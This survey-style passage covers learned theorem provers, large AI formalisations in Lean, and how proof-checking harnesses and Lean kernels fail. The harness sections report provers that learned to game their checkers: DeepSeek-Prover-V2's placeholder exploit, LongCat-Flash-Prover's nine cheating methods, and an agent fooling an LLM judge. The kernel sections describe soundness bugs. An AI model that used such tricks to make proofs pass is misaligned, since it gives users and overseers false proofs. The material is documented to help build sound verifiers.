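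Fairness gives completeness only if the inference rules are complete, meaning that they can derive a contradiction from any contradictory set of clauses. *Make E Smart Again* (2020) removed E's usual term ordering and literal selection, two settings that restrict which inferences the prover makes, to test how much a learned model could do on its own. Without these settings, the rules were no longer certain to be complete, so the prover had no guarantee of completeness even though it still used clause age as one of its selection criteria.

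Jakubův and Urban (2017) built ENIGMA, the best-known system for learned clause selection, into the prover E. It trains on earlier successful searches, treating clauses that contributed to the proof as positive examples and other selected clauses as negative. The proofs found with one model are then used to train the next. Because a search can generate millions of clauses, the first version scored them with a fast linear classifier. Later versions used decision trees and graph neural networks, and *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) made the scores independent of symbol names, so that a model could apply what it had learned to problems with different vocabulary.

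According to *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), ENIGMA in 2019 became the first learning-guided prover to achieve large improvements over the best saturation provers. The approach also works in Vampire, for which Suda (2021), in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, trained a network that uses only how the prover derived a clause and which axioms it used. The network improved Vampire's results by 41% on a selection of SMT problems, with the network's running time included.

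Whether the prover is fair depends on how it uses the scores. E can alternate between several selection rules, one of which can select clauses by age. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) describes another method, which puts all clauses with a positive prediction ahead of all those with a negative one and orders clauses by age only within each group. Used alone, this method is unfair, because an endless supply of positive clauses would keep the prover from ever reaching a negative one.

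The latest version of ENIGMA described in *The Isabelle ENIGMA* also filters newly generated clauses. Discarding clauses cannot produce a false contradiction, just as deleting them in a SAT proof cannot. But if a prover runs out of inferences after discarding clauses, it must return "unknown" instead of reporting that the conjecture does not follow.

### AlphaProof: predicted tactics and tree search

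Proof states and tactics are both text, so a language model can predict the next tactic from the current state. A single wrong prediction would end the proof, so many systems take several suggestions from the model and search the resulting tree. Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaProof this way. For each proof state, its 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics to try and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. This estimate is the learned *value*.

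The search repeats three steps. It follows promising tactics from the original goal to a state that it has not yet expanded. It then samples new tactics from the network and runs them in Lean, discarding any that fail and merging any that lead to the same state. Finally it updates the estimates along the path. At each state s on the way down, it picks the tactic a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

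Here Q(s, a) is γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a constant below 1, so short proofs score highest. The factor π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to tactic a in state s, and τ controls how strongly that probability counts. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried a in s, and the sum runs over all the tactics available in s. The second term is large for tactics to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and c(s) sets the term's weight.

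Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. For instance, proving "P and Q" requires proving both P and Q. AlphaProof works mainly on the subgoal it estimates to be hardest, because proofs of the easier subgoals are useless if the hardest one goes unproved. It measures a proof's length by its longest branch rather than by its total number of tactics. A split into parts that need three and five tactics therefore counts as five. This measure rewards splits into parts of similar difficulty.

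A wrong value estimate can send the search to the wrong part of the tree, and the search cannot try a tactic that the network never suggests. Neither error makes Lean accept an invalid proof. When the search finds a proof, AlphaProof writes the original statement and the proof to a file and has the standard Lean program check the proof again.

Training began with about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, followed by 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib. The main phase was reinforcement learning, which needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly at the first attempt. The wrong translations did little harm, because each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof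 could try to prove or refute. A scheduler favoured problems that the network solved only sometimes, and the network learned from every proof and disproof that Lean verified. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks), and the translations took another 100,000.

For each of the hardest problems, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof further trains a copy of its network on them before answering. The table shows the share of problems proved for different amounts of computation per problem, not counting the main training. The test sets contain school competition problems (miniF2F), past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

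| Average budget per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, and it roughly doubles the success rate on Putnam problems.

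At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, each after two to three days of extra training. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so another model, Gemini, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

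### Whole proofs and agents

A language model can also write a complete proof without consulting Lean between steps. It makes many independent attempts, and only one has to succeed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compares 7-billion-parameter models that write whole proofs with ones that search step by step. The paper's best whole-proof model proved 59.2% of miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem. InternLM2.5-StepProver, which searches a tree of tactics, proved 58.5% with a budget of 4 × 32 × 600 = 76,800 search expansions. These budgets are hard to compare because an expansion produces much less text than a whole proof.

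Kim and Yun also changed how such models are rewarded for failed proofs. Normally a proof that fails at its eighth tactic earns the same reward as one that fails at its first. They used Lean's error messages to treat the tactics before the first error more favourably than those after it. This raised one model's success rate on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, but made no difference on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems. The reward can still favour a harmful tactic, because Lean may accept a tactic that turns a provable goal into an unprovable one.

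The strongest recent systems are agents, which write part of a proof, run Lean, read the errors, look up lemmas and revise. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) collects their results. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

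Competition problems therefore no longer separate the best systems, and the new records are in research mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentioned a formal proof, by Axiom's system, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages.

### From 500,000 lines to 13 million

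Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, also led its formalisation. That took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. His list of milestones for *autoformalisation*, in which an AI translates a written proof into a formal one, covers a single year:

| Date | What AI formalised | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem (Math Inc.) | Humans helped whenever the AI got stuck |
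| January 2026 | Much of a topology textbook (Urban) | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.) | 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Large parts of textbooks (Meta) | 26 books |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 2026 | A new theorem on the breakdown of fluid equations with an outside force (OpenAI) | Published together with the result |

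Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of that proof in August 2026. They used about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof. Humans guided the mathematics only through occasional remarks about priorities.

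Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem statement separately and records which other statements its proof relies on. An agent could work on one theorem while other agents were still proving the lemmas its proof relied on.

The agents wrote the intermediate statements as well as the proofs, and some statements were false. A false lemma cannot get a valid proof, but agents may waste days trying to prove it or building on it, so other agents usually reviewed each statement first. The reviewers also made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes one from the last evening, when, after another agent objected, an agent realised that it had approved a false lemma. The mistake was to cancel a multiplication that cannot be cancelled. Similarly, doubling 1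 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a twelve-hour clock, so the doubling cannot be cancelled.

Working on theorems separately also creates a risk of circular reasoning. If the proof of X assumes Y and the proof of Y assumes X, each proof passes on its own, but neither theorem is established. A "proved" mark on the platform was therefore not enough, so the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole tree as one Lean project, in which a proof can use a theorem only after the kernel has accepted that theorem's own proof.

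Some large projects can be done without a company's resources. Anthropic's researchers also used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The cost of compiling and rechecking

The Fermat proof is open for anyone to check, but few people have a computer capable of checking it. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, tried to compile it on his own machine, which soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof compiled there but took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

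Anthropic reports that a complete build on such a machine takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, or about 560 core-hours. The proof has only about five times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line takes roughly four times as long to build. Claude's assessment of the code, which Anthropic published, suggests some reasons. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use, some of them 2,000 times the default. The agents also repeated a lot of work. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files duplicate one in another file word for word, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma.

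Such a proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. An update from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. A proof script can stop working when a tactic behaves differently or a lemma is renamed, so the failures did not cast doubt on the theorem. But anyone who wants to build on the result in a current version of Lean has to make the repairs first.

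Most of the time spent compiling Mathlib probably goes into running tactics to rebuild the proof terms rather than checking them in the kernel. Buzzard's comparison implies that Mathlib takes about 18 minutes to compile on 96 cores. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that a new external kernel checks all of Mathlib's finished terms in about 100 seconds with eight threads. It can skip the tactics because it reads an exported copy of the terms.

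Anthropic got the whole Fermat proof through an external kernel, with some small changes to make it faster, but de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the current approach does not scale to developments of this size. One project, on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, already has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura wants a more compact binary format for the exported terms, and external kernels that can check a development incrementally instead of starting again each time.

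## The software around the kernel, and provers trained against it

The kernel checks only the statement and proof that other programs produce from the submitted file, and a script later turns Lean's messages into a verdict. If the file compiled, that means only that Lean processed it without reporting an error. The stronger claim that the kernel accepted a proof of the intended statement requires that the result contains a theorem with exactly that statement, that the kernel has checked its proof, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.

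The *harness*, meaning the scripts and settings that pass a submitted proof to the checker and report the result, has to establish all of this. If it leaves a gap, a model trained on rewards from the harness can learn to exploit the gap.

### From submission to verdict

Suppose a user wants a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and a model returns a Lean file. The table lists each stage the file goes through and what could go wrong there.

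| Stage | Task | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns the text into a syntax tree | The file has changed Lean's notation, so the plus sign no longer means addition |
| Elaborator | Works out what each symbol refers to, runs the tactics and builds the statement and proof term | It uses a definition from the file under which every number is even |
| Build process | Compiles the files and runs any programs they contain | A program in the submission alters the user's own copy of the statement |
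| Kernel | Checks each proof term it receives | It never receives the theorem, or it accepts a proof that relies on an extra axiom |
| Report | Turns Lean's messages into a verdict | The harness looks for errors and ignores a warning that a proof is missing |

The kernel works correctly in all of these cases. When notation or definitions have been changed, it confirms a valid proof of the wrong statement. In an example that Rute (2025) posted on the Lean community's forum, a file redefines addition as multiplication and then proves a theorem that Lean displays as "1 + 0 = 0". The file builds successfully and passes the usual checks afterwards.

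The build stage is risky because a Lean file can define new tactics, which run during compilation. Compiling a stranger's file therefore runs their code with the user's permissions.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. According to the manual, the editor's check marks beside a proved theorem are enough for everyday work. For greater assurance, users can print the axioms behind a theorem or run lean4checker, which sends the compiled theorems through the kernel again. This is useful because Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel's check. For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a stricter program called comparator.

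### Placeholders, axioms and native_decide

Lean's counterpart to the assume statement in Dafny and Verus is the placeholder "sorry". Lean accepts it in place of any proof and issues only a warning, so the file still compiles. A harness that searches the file for the word can miss the placeholder, because some tactics insert it without the word appearing in the text. Printing the proof's axioms is more reliable, because Lean represents the placeholder as an axiom and the list includes every axiom the proof uses, even indirectly through a lemma.

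Placeholders in the problem file are also a risk. Benchmarks usually state each problem as a theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean then lets later theorems cite it as if it were proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends using the keyword "proof_wanted" instead, so that Lean checks that the statement is well formed but doesn't let other theorems cite it.

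A file can also declare its own axioms, including the theorem itself, which then has a one-line proof. The defence is to permit only a short list of axioms. Lean's three standard axioms let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, merge equivalent objects into one, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. The problem files need the same check. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic checker on ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, it found 199 unsound axioms.

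The tactic *native_decide* adds an axiom of another kind. Lean can settle some statements by calculation, such as the claim that 8,051 is not prime. The ordinary tactic, *decide*, has the kernel do the calculation, which can be slow. The tactic *native_decide* compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. The trusted computing base then includes Lean's compiler and any fast code that replaces a function's logical definition. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known bugs in these parts have allowed proofs of a contradiction.

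*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one such bug, which the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. If the part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that uses both results reaches a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks.

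The false result entered the proof as an axiom and appeared in the printed list of axioms, so this was not a kernel bug. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

A prover can use native_decide without cheating. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on Meituan's 560-billion-parameter prover, includes a proof outline that uses the tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms would reject this step even though the result is correct, so the model would have to prove it another way.

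### How comparator works

Lean's developers built comparator for a series of competitions between AI systems. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user writes a reference file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The user also lists the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. The model's submission is a separate file that states the theorem again and proves it. Comparator then takes these steps:

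1. It builds the reference file in a *sandbox*, which restricts what a running program can do. Programs inside can read the computer's files but can write to hardly anything except the project's build directory.
2. It exports the compiled reference, that is, writes out its statements, definitions and proofs in a format that other programs can read.
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way.
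4. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
5. It traces the axioms behind the submitted proof and rejects any that the user has not permitted.
6. It sends the whole exported submission through Lean's kernel, and through a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

In the example about even numbers, a submission with its own definition of "even" fails at step 4, because comparator checks definitions as well as the displayed text. A placeholder or an added axiom fails at step 5. If the submission switched off the kernel's check during the build, step 6 supplies the missing check.

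Comparator also avoids loading compiled Lean files directly, because Lean maps these files into memory without checking them. A sophisticated attacker could exploit this.

The guarantee still depends on several things:

- The reference file, everything it imports and the build settings must be trustworthy.
- The user must not have compiled the submission earlier outside the sandbox, because its code could have altered the reference file.
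- The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware must work correctly.
- The exporter and comparator itself must work correctly.
- The kernel must be correct or, if the user runs two, at least one of them must be.

Comparator alone is not enough for problems that leave the answer open. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a conjecture is true. The reference file has a gap for the answer, and a submission must fill the gap and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. A submission can give the conjecture itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's documentation requires a person or another program to review every answer to such a problem.

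SafeVerify is another tool for checking submissions. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that gives its prover a fixed theorem statement and uses SafeVerify as one of its checks. After a rejection, a language model decides whether the error was in the mathematics or the code. It normally treats a changed statement or a forbidden word as a code error, to be repaired without changing the mathematics.

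### How training turns a rare fault into a target

A fault that one proof in 10,000 triggers by accident has little effect on an ordinary test, but training can teach a model to trigger it often. Suppose that on a very hard problem, one attempt in 100,000 is a real proof and one in 10,000 triggers the fault. About ten of every eleven accepted attempts trigger the fault. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so from this problem the model mostly learns to trigger the fault. Earning reward through a fault in the scoring instead of by doing the task is called *reward hacking*.

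The best-known case in Lean involves the tactic *apply?*, which searches the library for lemmas that might help and is meant for interactive use. If it remains in a finished proof, it leaves a placeholder.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) presents two provers, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition. The smaller solved 13 that the larger had not, and it often used certain lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The paper presents this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

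Some of these solutions proved nothing. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs, two of them among the small model's Putnam solutions and one on miniF2F. The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that processes a file before the kernel sees it:

1. The tactic apply? inserted a placeholder without reporting an error.
2. The lemmas about cardinal numbers caused a mismatch between *universe levels*, the levels into which Lean sorts its types.
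3. Because of the mismatch, Lean stopped before it passed the theorem to the kernel or added it to the list of proved results.
4. The usual warning about placeholders comes later in the process, so it never appeared.

The harness detected no errors and counted the problem as solved. According to Rute, the DeepSeek team had relied on an interface that runs Lean code and returns its messages. Checking that the theorem existed after the run would have exposed the fault. Lean 4.20.0 fixed it, and the proof-search tool in *LeanTree* (2025) bans `apply?` by default.

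Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address this bug. Comparator's documented steps suggest that it does, because a theorem that Lean never recorded would be missing from the exported submission.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested how often the small DeepSeek model still produces such proofs. They used Lean 4.15.0, which does record the theorems, but with a dependence on the placeholder's axiom. They printed the axioms of every proof that compiled, from both independent attempts and a tree search over proof plans.

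| Method | Attempts per Putnam problem | Problems solved before the audit | Problems solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the solutions. With 128 attempts, the tree search found about two and a half times as many real solutions as independent attempts did, and more than twice as many false ones. Its reward depended partly on compilation results, so it could favour plans that led to either real or false solutions. The same audit found no false proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model.

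The finished proofs don't show when or why the DeepSeek model learned this pattern. Meituan's experience is more direct evidence, because its researchers saw the change during training. The pass rate of LongCat-Flash-Prover rose abruptly around step 80. The harness, based on existing open-source tools, checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The researchers found nine kinds of cheating:

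- replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name
- telling Lean to stop reading before it reaches the theorem
- adding unproved assumptions
- changing Lean's syntax or the programs that process it
- marking code as unsafe to avoid Lean's safety checks
- declaring variables that bring in a contradictory assumption
- redefining concepts that the statement uses
- changing how Lean interprets an operation such as divisibility
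- altering definitions supplied with the problem

They wrote a stricter check that parses the original problem and the submission and compares their structure. They then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. To compare the two models, they had each one write proofs for the same 1,024 training problems. The table shows the share of proofs that passed as they added each check.

| Checks | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
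|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file also passes the structural check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The exploiting model scored far higher on the original measure, but only 286 of its proofs passed every check, compared with 499 from the repaired model. So the exploit had also displaced real proofs. The repair was incomplete, since the structural check still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs that had passed the first two checks.

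The structural check also relies on its designers to anticipate each kind of trick, because it looks for suspicious features in the source text. Comparator avoids this weakness by examining the theorem and proof that come out of the build, however the submission produced them.

### Harness loopholes and kernel bugs

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from the `apply?` case that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

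The two claims concern somewhat different behaviour. Breitner was discussing whether an agent might look for a kernel bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. The DeepSeek and LongCat models probably only had to stumble on a pattern that worked, and training made it more frequent. The bug in the DeepSeek case was in Lean's front end, not its kernel.

The word "any" is too strong, since the Goedel and Kimina models showed no sign of the apply? exploit in the same tests. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model has already produced. Adding an axiom or ending a file early takes one line, so a model is likely to try it at some point, but a kernel bug may require an unusual construction that random variation rarely produces.

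Breitner's observation is also only limited reassurance. He notes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in Lean's kernel that year. An agent that can find such bugs on request could presumably also exploit one if its training rewarded the result.

Harness loopholes and kernel bugs need different defences. With a harness loophole, the kernel has either checked nothing or correctly checked a different theorem or a proof with extra assumptions. A second kernel would give the same result, so the harness needs to be fixed. A kernel bug can let an invalid proof pass even when the statement and axioms are exactly as intended. A perfect harness could then still report a false theorem as proved, unless another kernel rejected the proof.

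### Testing a verifier before training

Meituan found its loopholes only after the model had learned to use them. The same happened in *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong ones. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answers. They also test the verifier by taking runs known to be correct and changing them in ways that should or should not affect the verdict.

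*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies such tests before training starts. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, for commands to software tools and for short programs, along with a strict version of each. The faulty checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers in the test sets, and the strict ones accepted none. These rates depend on which bugs and test cases Ray chose. A more general result is that a search using only the rewards found exploits quickly. Choosing from a fixed set of answer templates, it needed at most two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and at most four in all of them.

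In the tests, the faulty arithmetic checker accepted the first number anywhere in the answer. The most effective repair was to require a clearly marked final answer, which reduced false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Reading numbers more strictly eliminated the rest. But a stricter checker can also fail to read more answers. Of two existing answer checkers that Ray tested, the stricter one accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76% of the test answers, compared with 90% for the other.

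Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* whether such an audit can predict what training will do. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute exactly which features of the request determined the decision. They compared scores based on this computation with scores from several flawed verifiers.

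One flawed verifier checked whether the reasons cited were enough to explain the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Before training, it scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time and tended to give scores that were too high. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. The model's reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87.

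Another verifier checked only the decision, not the reasons for it. Nearly every answer soon earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Together, the audit and a short trial run predicted which kind of failure each verifier would cause, but they did not reliably predict how much damage it would do. The amount of damage varied when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings.

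Neither Ray nor Arunkumar and colleagues tested a Lean harness, but the same approach would work there. A developer could write one file for each of LongCat's nine kinds of cheating, then check that the harness rejects them all and still accepts a set of real proofs. This test would miss new kinds of cheating, so it would also help to run comparator on a sample of the accepted proofs throughout training. If the harness kept accepting proofs that comparator rejected, the developer could stop the run before the model learned much from the fault.

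## Bugs in the kernel and the use of several kernels

A good harness ensures that the kernel receives the right theorem and a complete proof, but it can't ensure that the kernel checks the proof correctly. If the kernel accepts a proof of one false statement, that statement can be used to prove any other. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Doubling both sides gives 0 = 2, and adding 8,051 to both sides gives 8,051 = 8,053. Since 8,051 is composite, 8,053 must be composite too, although it is prime. Only the proof of 0 = 1 was invalid, since the later steps follow ordinary rules of arithmetic.

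People who look for kernel bugs try to prove False, a statement that has no proof in a consistent logic. Once someone knows how to prove False in a kernel, its acceptance of a proof from an untrusted source is no longer good evidence for the theorem. Proofs written in good faith probably still hold, because they are unlikely to depend on the faulty code. Users can check this by rerunning the old proofs in a repaired kernel.

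### Faulty code and inconsistent logic

Mario Carneiro, who develops a Lean kernel called lean4lean, distinguished two claims on the Lean community's forum in October 2023:

1. Everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's logic.
2. Lean's logic has a model in set theory, so False is not a theorem.

The first claim is false if the kernel has a bug, which its programmers can fix. The second is false if the rules themselves lead to a contradiction. Every bug-free kernel for that logic would then accept a proof of False, so checking the proof with a second one would not help.

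Logics have failed in this way. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. This set is an element of itself if and only if it is not. Hales recounts that mathematicians responded with axioms that don't allow such sets and with type theory, in which one cannot write the definition. Lean uses a type theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a closely related type theory. He also showed how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist.

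Carneiro later gave a similar translation for Lean, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would also be a contradiction in a well-studied set theory. Carneiro worried more about the first claim, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, where interactions between many features had repeatedly caused soundness bugs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel does more work, some of which Carneiro's original consistency proof did not cover.

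### AI-assisted bug hunting in 2026

By March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Tristan Stérin's *In search of falsehood* and de Moura's *Who Watches the Provers?* discuss them.

In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel and so share its memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug, number 14484 in Lean's public list, did not affect comparator, the strict checking program described in the previous section. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July.

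Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

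On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it as bug 14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. This bug was more serious than the first because it could also make comparator accept an invalid proof, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms.

The bug was in how the kernel handled *inductive types*, which are defined by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is *nested* if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested definitions into simpler ones. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that certain arguments disappeared during this translation, so the kernel never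 checked them. De Moura classes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

An ordinary Lean file cannot trigger the bug, because the software that runs before the kernel checks the arguments and reports the error. Kumar's file contained a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could also write the compiled files by hand or change the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject the definition.

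Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two earlier fixes. Five of the twelve repair soundness bugs and a sixth repairs a possible one. The others correct lesser faults or add precautions. Two of the five soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz file, could get a false theorem past comparator unless comparator also ran a second kernel. De Moura published another postmortem on 24 August, about the wider bug hunt. Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, describes a short spike of such discoveries that summer in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

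### How much a second kernel adds

Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept a given bad proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. In general, the probability is

P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does).

If the kernels share some code or design, the second factor can be far larger than 1 in 1,000. If it is 1/2, the result is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure for independent errors. Lean4lean gave no protection against the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and included the same fault.

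The number of kernels can therefore exaggerate how much independent evidence they provide. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean kernels on a common set of tests, had 36 by December 2026, but some are modified copies of others. For example, sonanoda is a version of the Rust kernel nanoda that omits some comparisons to save time, so any fault in the rest of nanoda's code is likely to be in both.

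The figure of 1 in a million applies to a single bad proof chosen without regard to the kernels' faults, so it doesn't hold when someone searches for bad proofs, even if the kernels' errors are independent. Someone who tries a million different bad proofs on both kernels has about a 63% chance that at least one passes both. An attacker who knows a bug in each kernel may need only one attempt.

The Collatz file came close to this last case. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently of the official kernel, and it checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped. But an older version had an unrelated bug, which made it miss a wrong type name in one kind of expression. Kumar's file put such an expression in an argument that the official kernel skipped, so both the official kernel and the older nanoda accepted the file. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed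 it, a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

An attacker cannot always use two such bugs, one in each kernel, to get a false proof past both. Suppose one kernel accepts a faulty step of type A and the other accepts a faulty step of type B. Both kernels reject a file that contains both steps, since each rejects the step that the other accepts. The attacker needs a single faulty step that both kernels accept. That was possible here because the official kernel did not check the relevant place at all, so any faulty step that nanoda accepted could go there.

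Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second kernels are worth the large amount of memory that Lean uses to store proof terms for them. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional faults that Selsam's search had found. A second kernel can therefore block an attack, but people found those faults by looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's theorem. De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that both kernels should be kept up to date.

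### Smaller kernels

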